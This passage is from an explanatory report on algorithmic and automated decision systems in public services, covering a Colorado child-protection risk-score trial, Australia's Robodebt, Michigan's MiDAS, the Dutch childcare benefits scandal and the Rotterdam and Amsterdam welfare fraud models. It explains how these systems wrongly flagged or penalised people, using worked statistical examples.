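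Davies says any effect on families would have been minimal because his staff never relied on the scores, and the council says analytics never replaced professional judgement. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, believes the models seriously affected some young people. It may be impossible to find out who is right because the code and records are missing.

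The Bristol case also complicates the argument about Allegheny's data. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that some of Bristol's variables could stand in for poverty. But the models became worse at finding vulnerable children once they no longer had the council's social data. An agency that removes such data to make its tool fairer needs to check whether the tool then misses more vulnerable children.

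### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence for these tools comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 children that Grimon and Mills ran in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. The tool came from the same research centre as Allegheny's and had the same target and 20-point scale. It used a narrower set of inputs, mostly past contact with child protection and nothing from the new allegation, and it set no default decision.

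About 170 workers took part, in teams of around five. Each team read out the allegation, looked up the family's history and agreed whether to investigate. Teams chose to investigate about 30% of the time. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first appeared, and it stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams could see scores for only one of the groups. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

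Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on child protection workers' decisions. They chose six kinds of hospital visit in advance as signs of possible maltreatment.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
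| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the six results meets that standard on its own, including the 21% fall in injuries, but all six are in the same direction. Combined into a single index, they show a statistically significant improvement of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The share of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell from about 15 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. Grimon and Mills had not specified the index or the extreme-harm comparison in advance, so both deserve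 some caution.

Technical faults provided a useful check. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, workers tried to look up the score while the system was temporarily down. Those children fared about the same as children in the group without scores. The trial found no clear effect on later reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

The results on disparities are promising but weaker. Without the tool, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children experienced more harm than other children. With it, these gaps shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how they used their statistical software. Allegheny County's summary still lists the reduction in hospitalisation disparities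 as significant.

The tool also seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black. The gap nearly vanished when teams could see the scores. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and one group in this comparison had just 23.

When teams could see the scores, they chose better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and the total number of investigations did not rise. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards, though this result was only marginally significant.

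The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. With the tool, teams mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up a long family history, so the team could focus on whether the new allegation meant something had changed. They cannot rule out that seeing any number at all simply reminded people to think about the family's past.

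Larimer County is predominantly white and richer than average, and it makes these decisions in teams, so the results may not apply everywhere. They also don't support letting the software decide. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, children would probably have done no better than they did when teams used the scores at their own discretion. Hispanic and low-income families would have faced more investigations.

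Requiring an investigation above a certain score, similar to Allegheny's default, also seemed to offer little benefit. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom teams chose not to investigate later suffered much more harm than average, so such a rule might have protected some of them. When teams could see the scores, most of that excess harm disappeared, leaving much less for the rule to prevent.

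## How did automated rules produce false debts and fraud findings?

Under Allegheny's default rule, a high score leads to an investigation, and the outcome depends on what the investigator finds. Australia's Robodebt scheme and MiDAS, the computer system of Michigan's unemployment agency, had much harsher defaults. If someone did not explain a mismatch between two sets of records, Robodebt assigned them a debt and MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Both systems were rule-based, and together they produced claims that nearly half a million people owed money.

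### A year's pay in equal slices

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment depends on it. The tax office also records their pay, but as a total for a longer period. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), from about July 2015 the Department of Human Services checked people's reports by spreading that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, which is called income averaging.

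Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no income for those fortnights.

| Income per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigned to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Suppose, to simplify the benefit rules, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to only A$125, so the department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

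Suppose a man with the same job claims the full benefit during his 13 fortnights of work, hides his earnings, and claims nothing while he is out of work. He owes A$7,150, because he was not entitled to any of the benefit. Averaging would give him the same A$5,525 debt as the woman, because their annual incomes are the same and no calculation that uses only the annual total can tell them apart.

Averaging is reliable for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for the official inquiry, pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

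### Proving that you owe nothing

A mismatch in the records is a good reason to ask someone a question, but Robodebt held people liable for the averaged amount if they did not supply enough information to explain the difference. This reversed the burden of proof, because people had to show that they had not been overpaid before the government had shown that they had.

People often struggled to find the payslips they needed, because the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010-11 financial year and they had left those jobs years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also describes letters that gave no phone number. If people did not reply, the department could send debt collectors after them or take their tax refunds.

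The department sometimes added a penalty, which by law required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. According to the inquiry's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, internal legal advice seemed to be based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something. The department therefore used a guess about when people had earned money to prove both that they owed a debt and that they had broken the law.

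The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some did owe money. When the department recalculated certain debts without averaging, it found that people owed at least as much as it had already taken. But The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme drove some very poor people into severe debt and that some went without food. The Federal Court noted many documented deaths connected to the debts, and several mothers told the inquiry about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

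### Legal warnings before the first letter

Australian law required the government to work out benefits from a person's actual income in each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might not comply. Policy staff there added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed they should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By early March, the proposal for the cabinet said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said the method of assessing income would stay the same. The cabinet approved the proposal.

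The government presented the scheme as a way to recover overpayments from people who had declared their income incorrectly, and expected large savings. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The inquiry found that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier legal advice and never asked why it had apparently changed. It did not accept his answer that, as a minister, he set a direction, respected the public service's expertise and expected officials to deliver.

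After the letters went out, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it. By early 2017 the scheme's problems were widely known. The inquiry found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. The scheme continued until November 2019. SBS reports that the Federal Court found averaging unlawful that year.

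The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Among its 57 recommendations, the commission said agencies should explain in plain language how automated decisions work, let independent experts examine the rules, and stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. It also recommended requiring officials to attach any advice that a proposal needs new legislation, so that legal warnings are more likely to reach the cabinet.

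In 2021 the government settled a class action for A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for people whose money the government had taken. The inquiry then made public thousands of documents, which claimants used to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, in addition to the first settlement.

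People who had money taken can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric injury. For the first time, some bereaved relatives and partners can also claim. About 125,000 people have registered. The last payments are due in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Michigan's system used a similar shortcut but accused people of fraud. MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, went live in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how a case could move through it:

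1. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, it spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who had worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning while unemployed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had a list of possible answers, such as "I needed the money".
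3. People who had chosen online contact had 10 days to reply, and others had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS found that they had committed fraud. It reached the same finding if they chose "I needed the money" or said that somebody else had filed or certified the claim, even if they had denied any intention to mislead.
4. MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and often different case numbers. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the person. The other accused them of deliberate deception without giving reasons.
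5. It demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Interest ran at 1% a month.
6. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. It then moved to intercept their tax refunds, and if these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

Many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline for an appeal had passed. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped receiving benefits long ago and had little reason to check their online accounts. They received email alerts to check their accounts, but the alerts did not mention fraud. When the post office returned letters, the agency did not mark the addresses as out of date, and MiDAS kept using them.

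Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, had a different kind of mismatch. A former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. An examiner opened a fraud case, MiDAS posted the questionnaire, and Cahoo did not reply. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo said she had been unaware of the accusation, but the court noted that someone had opened her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. Even people who read the questionnaire, however, could not learn from it what they had supposedly done.

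Replying did not always help either. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested on time when the agency demanded $19,910, but it took his tax refund while his protest was still unresolved. Three months later the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money.

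### What the 93% means

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and began to review old ones. In December 2016 it reported that it had overturned 93% of 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Two months later it said about 50,000 cases, affecting about 40,000 residents, were still under review. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the full results, which covered somewhat more people (49,910).

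| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review: decided by the computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review: started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review: all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The full review left out nearly 5,000 cases that people had already appealed. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

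The 93% applies only to the cases in the first review, though people often quote it as MiDAS's overall error rate. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so the figure doesn't show that 93% of those people had received the right benefits. In most of the cases that the full review reversed, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In others, the employer had reported the person's wages for the quarter, but the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed for.

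MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the 93% suggests. Its most damaging mistake was to treat them as fraud. Someone overpaid by $1,000 through an honest misunderstanding should have had to repay at most $1,000, but MiDAS would have billed them $5,000 plus interest.

How much of this was automatic is disputed. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have resulted from "auto-adjudication", the claimants' name for the process, although its own review described 64% of the cases as decided by the computer program. The two figures are probably based on different definitions. A finding would be no more reliable if staff recorded that a questionnaire had not come back, or applied the same decision rules by hand.

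### Michigan's defence and the court cases

Michigan officials said automation would make fraud decisions faster and better. CSG, a contractor on the project, also recommended it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. That reluctance may have been one of the old system's better safeguards.

Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director six months after MiDAS started, argued that nobody had automated such decisions before and that federal rules did not forbid it. But in November 2015 the US Labor Department concluded that Michigan had broken federal law in several ways, including by finding deliberate deception without a staff member assessing it and by relying on estimated wages.

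Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had earlier advised against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. The same federal court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* gives a fairer account of Moffet-Massey's role than many others do. She switched off the automated findings after staff told her that MiDAS was labeling problems such as late filing as fraud, and before the Labor Department first wrote to her about it. But the court also found evidence that she had approved the inadequate forms and the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

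Claimants had mixed results in court. In 2019 a federal appeals court let them pursue claims that officials had taken their property without fair notice or a hearing. In 2023 it ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). In a separate case against the agency itself, the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights.

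The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people were able to share the money, according to their lawyers at Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. That was a small fraction of those accused. The agency also agreed to a $55 million fund in a later case about ordering people to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. It had evidently continued this practice after turning off the automated fraud findings.

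### Silence as a confession

Robodebt and MiDAS both treated a discrepancy as proof of debt or fraud, and a failure to explain it as an admission. Such rules appeal to agencies because staff can close a case without investigating it. But silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent people.

Suppose an agency sends a questionnaire to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud, and 40% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent fail to reply because they have moved or no longer check their account. A rule that treats a missing reply as fraud would find 400 people guilty, of whom 40 actually are. Only 10% of its findings would be correct, the same share the agency could expect from picking 400 names at random. The share could be even lower if people who commit fraud watch their accounts closely and so reply more often. When Michigan's examiners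 reviewed the findings that rested only on a failure to respond, they overturned all of them.

Poor notices made the rule worse, because fewer innocent people replied or knew what to say. Early collection then made each mistake more harmful, because a person who has already lost a tax refund has to correct a false debt with less money for rent, food or legal help.

Better prediction might have reduced the number of people harmed by identifying the mismatches most likely to be real overpayments, so that the agencies could leave everyone else alone. But the agencies would still have needed evidence about each person they pursued. Even if a model had correctly estimated a 90% chance that an Australian had been overpaid, that estimate would not have shown how much the person earned each fortnight, which the law required the department to know. In Michigan, wage records could not show whether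 someone had meant to deceive the agency.

Better predictions would have helped both agencies less than more accurate facts. Michigan already asked employers to list wages week by week, and could have asked again when an employer did not. Training a model on the agencies' past findings would not have supplied the missing facts. MiDAS made default findings against people who did not respond to its mail, so a model trained on those findings would have partly predicted who doesn't respond.

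## Can a fraud-risk score be made fair and useful?

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a predictive tool and rules at least as harsh as Robodebt's. Parents who use registered childcare can claim an allowance towards the cost. The tax authority paid it in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and checked the details later. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded sums that many could not repay. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

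### What the Dutch model did

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the risk model, which the tax authority had used since 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each new application, or change to an existing one, a score from 0 to 1 based on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.

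One employee said staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores each month. The tax authority said they checked every application that scored above 0.8, then the highest scores below it. Staff could not see why the model had selected an application. A high score usually led to a request for documents and could delay payment.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The head of the benefits office said that being foreign raised the risk score but was never enough by itself to make it high. The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. A foreign applicant's right to the allowance depended on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The data protection authority found that using nationality was discriminatory, and also unlawful because less intrusive information would have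 been enough.

Officials also used nationality outside the model. They counted applications by nationality, and in two fraud investigations they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory too. It also found that the tax authority had no right to keep records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the model never used. The tax publisher Nextens reported that the data protection authority later fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the data.

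### How small errors became large debts

The harshest part of the system was the repayment rule. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, calls it the "all or nothing approach". Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not document that payment or the hours of care, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Some families had received about €30,000 a year, and the demands could go back five years.

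Dutch law did not clearly require the tax office to reclaim large sums in childcare benefits over small unjustified amounts. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that nothing obliged the office to reclaim €10,000 because a parent could not justify €10. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court sided with the tax office until October 2019.

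Political pressure made things worse after the public learned in 2013 that a criminal gang had brought people to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then leave. The tax authority set up an anti-fraud team, which assumed that 80% of the parents in a suspect group were "bad" and 20% were "good". In its best-known case, the team investigated a childminding agency and unlawfully stopped payments to whole groups of parents, but found no fraud.

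Between 2012 and 2019, the tax authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 parents as guilty of malice or gross negligence. The label was unjustified in 94% of cases, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded their reasons, or had not told the parents those reasons.

The algorithm caused only part of the scandal, although popular accounts often blame it for the whole. If it selected 100 applications a month, it would have picked about 8,400 from 2013 to 2019, far fewer than the number of people labelled. The anti-fraud team also chose its targets separately, often by investigating childcare providers. The model did harm foreign parents by making them more likely to enter a process that could ruin them. But the repayment rule would have led to huge demands for small mistakes even if the model had been perfectly accurate. Under a fair rule, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged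 would usually have faced a delay and some paperwork.

### Who were the victims?

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to official answers published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). About 60% of them received the minimum payment of €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion.

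By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had asked for further damages, but only 3,300 of those claims were complete. Courts had ordered the recovery office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, warned that this deadline was in doubt. The foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In 2017, as the tax authority's chief legal adviser, Palmen had written a memo warning of serious problems with the benefit. Parliament did not see the full memo until December 2020.

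The number of victims is uncertain. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the recovery office later recognised as victims after a full assessment. But Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved told the newspaper NRC in June 2026 that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If they are right, nearly half of the recognised victims were not victims, and at least €600 million went to the wrong people. The government will not ask for the money back. The sources also said that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims.

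The state's liability may also grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to one victim's children. Members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk. Each year the city investigated, on average, about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. Some investigations only involved checking documents, while in others investigators visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

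The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how they analysed it. The city had trained the model on people it had investigated before, each labelled as fraud or not fraud. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, around 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees. Each tree assessed a person using up to nine questions and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

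To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the reporters made two copies of the training data that differed only in that characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They ran both copies through the model and compared how many people it rated high-risk.

| Everyone changed to | Compared with everyone changed to | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
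| Women | Men | 1.25 |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Having passed it 720 days ago | More than 1.5 |
| Poor Dutch on all the language measures | Good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 |

Age affected the score more than any other single input. Changing only people's ages moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher. But the higher scores for young people were based on few examples, since only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients.

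The experiment proves that the model treated otherwise identical people differently because of their gender or language. It does not show whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men, because the city did not release the results of the investigations. Some of the invented people may also have been unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a small child.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. When the city investigated a random sample, about 21% had broken some rule. If "50% better" means that the model's hit rate was one and a half times as high, investigating 1,000 people it picked would have uncovered about 315 violations, compared with 210 among 1,000 people chosen at random. Profiling 30,000 people would have helped the city find about 105 extra cases, and it would still have investigated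 about 685 people who had done nothing wrong.

The city argued that the law requires people to report changes in their income or living situation, and that finding an unreported change early keeps a debt from growing. This is a good reason to check people, but it doesn't justify using a weak score to choose whom to check. It also suggests that the model's target was too broad, because "illegality" covered so many kinds of violation that the model had no single pattern to learn.

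Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, two years before the investigation appeared. According to WIRED's account, republished by the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city changed the inputs four times before giving up. It accepted the reporters' main findings and agreed that language was an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

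### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam wanted to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select new welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already made that choice, and more than half of the investigations they started found nothing wrong. The city hoped to find more errors with fewer investigations, saving €2.4 million a year and keeping up to 125 people out of debt collection.

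Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how carefully the city developed Smart Check, its fraud-risk score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and past benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff could see how each input affected the score. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check.

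Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to use fewer inputs and to stop using age as one of them. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, saying it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city then had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model, and they look quite different depending on the measure of fairness.

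| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the test and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited an investigation. As with COMPAS, no imperfect model could have equalised all the measures, because those rates differed.

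Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that the same share of each group would be wrongly investigated. This is reasonable, but it can hide unequal treatment of people who have made no error. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of each of two groups, and 50% of the first group and 90% of the second have made no error. A person who has made no error then has a 20% chance of being flagged in the first group and an 11% chance in the second.

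### Correcting the bias

By the city's measure, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

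To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the records contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and that investigators found problems with 200 of the first group and 300 of the second. A simple version of the method would work like this:

1. Across both groups, half of the applicants had problems, so the aim is to make each group look as if half of its members did.
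2. Each Western applicant with a problem counts as 1.25 people, which turns 200 into 250. Each one without a problem counts as 0.83, which turns 300 into 250.
3. Each non-Western applicant with a problem counts as 0.83, and each one without a problem as 1.25.

After reweighting, the model learns from data in which nationality has no connection with problems. If the original difference came from biased investigations, this removes a distortion. But if the difference was real, the model learns something false about how often each group makes errors. An agency cannot tell from past investigations alone which is true.

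The method largely worked in Amsterdam's tests. The model became about equally likely to wrongly flag Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model became less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

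### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

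The tool probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had merited an investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily be random. If it had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the numbers would be about 240 and 293, a difference much less likely to be random.

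The two published accounts also differ on how the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's version says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the pilot only with earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

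### Did responsible design fail?

De Zwart thinks the project was a bad idea from the start, and that no amount of testing could make it legitimate to judge people by what others like them had done. On this view, the checks made a harmful idea look respectable. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. She also objected that the city had told the council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

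The opposite reading is that the safeguards worked. Amsterdam set out what success would look like, tested the model on real applications, and stopped when it failed. Rotterdam, by contrast, used a weak model for about four years. Smart Check's cost was also small compared with the €2.4 million a year Amsterdam had hoped to save, so a trial was a reasonable risk.

The second reading is more convincing as an account of the testing. Only the live pilot showed that the corrected model had no advantage over caseworkers. If the city had relied on its earlier laboratory results, it would have put the model into full use. But the pilot does not resolve de Zwart's objection, which would apply even to an accurate model. Ending the pilot did not make the system fair either. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers alone, a choice that Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called "a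 bit like no decision". The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers' decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use.

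### Sweden, France and Britain

Amsterdam was unusually open about its model. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that a model used by Sweden's social insurance agency disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. CNAF, the French family benefits agency, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. By 2025 campaigners were taking CNAF to court, claiming that the model discriminated against disabled people and people with low incomes.

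Britain's Universal Credit advances model has better published results than Rotterdam's model. DWP found what it was looking for 2.9 times as often in flagged cases as in its control sample. Rotterdam's ratio was about 1.5, though the two agencies were looking for different things. A flag from the British model is also less intrusive, since an honest applicant typically faces only a short delay.

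### What a random audit can find

An agency that investigates only the people it suspects learns nothing about everyone else. Rotterdam's training data combined random checks with investigations of anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, such as one covering all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. The city would have overestimated how common violations were by more than a factor of two if it had relied on the training data alone.

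A random audit, in which the agency investigates people chosen by lottery, corrects this. If Rotterdam investigated 1,000 random recipients and found 210 violations, it could estimate that about 18% to 24% of all recipients, or roughly 5,500 to 7,100 people, had broken a rule. The 315 violations in the model's top 1,000 would then be only about 5% of the total. Investigating only flagged people can show how many flags are wrong, but not how many violations the model misses.

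Random audits are also the best way to find out whether groups differ. If investigators had focused on migrants in the past, the records would contain more migrants with violations even if everybody broke the rules equally often, much as patrols can inflate a neighbourhood's crime figures. In a random sample, each group's violation rate doesn't depend on whom officials suspected. Amsterdam could have used such a sample to judge whether reweighting was removing a real difference or one created by past investigations.

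Fraud can be so rare that a random sample reveals little about small groups. At the 3% rate that the Participation Council cited, an audit of 1,000 applications would find about 30 cases, too few to compare migrant women with other applicants. Random selection also does not remove investigators' prejudices, and Amsterdam admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. It would help if two investigators judged the same files independently, without seeing the applicant's nationality.

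Audits also burden innocent people. In Rotterdam, 79% of those chosen at random had done nothing wrong, so searching their homes to improve statistics would be hard to justify. Checking documents while payments continue is much easier to defend.

A well-designed audit can also count people who receive too little. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An audit of existing claims would miss those residents, but it could find claimants the city had underpaid, which a model trained only to detect fraud is not designed to do.

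## Does human review catch the errors?

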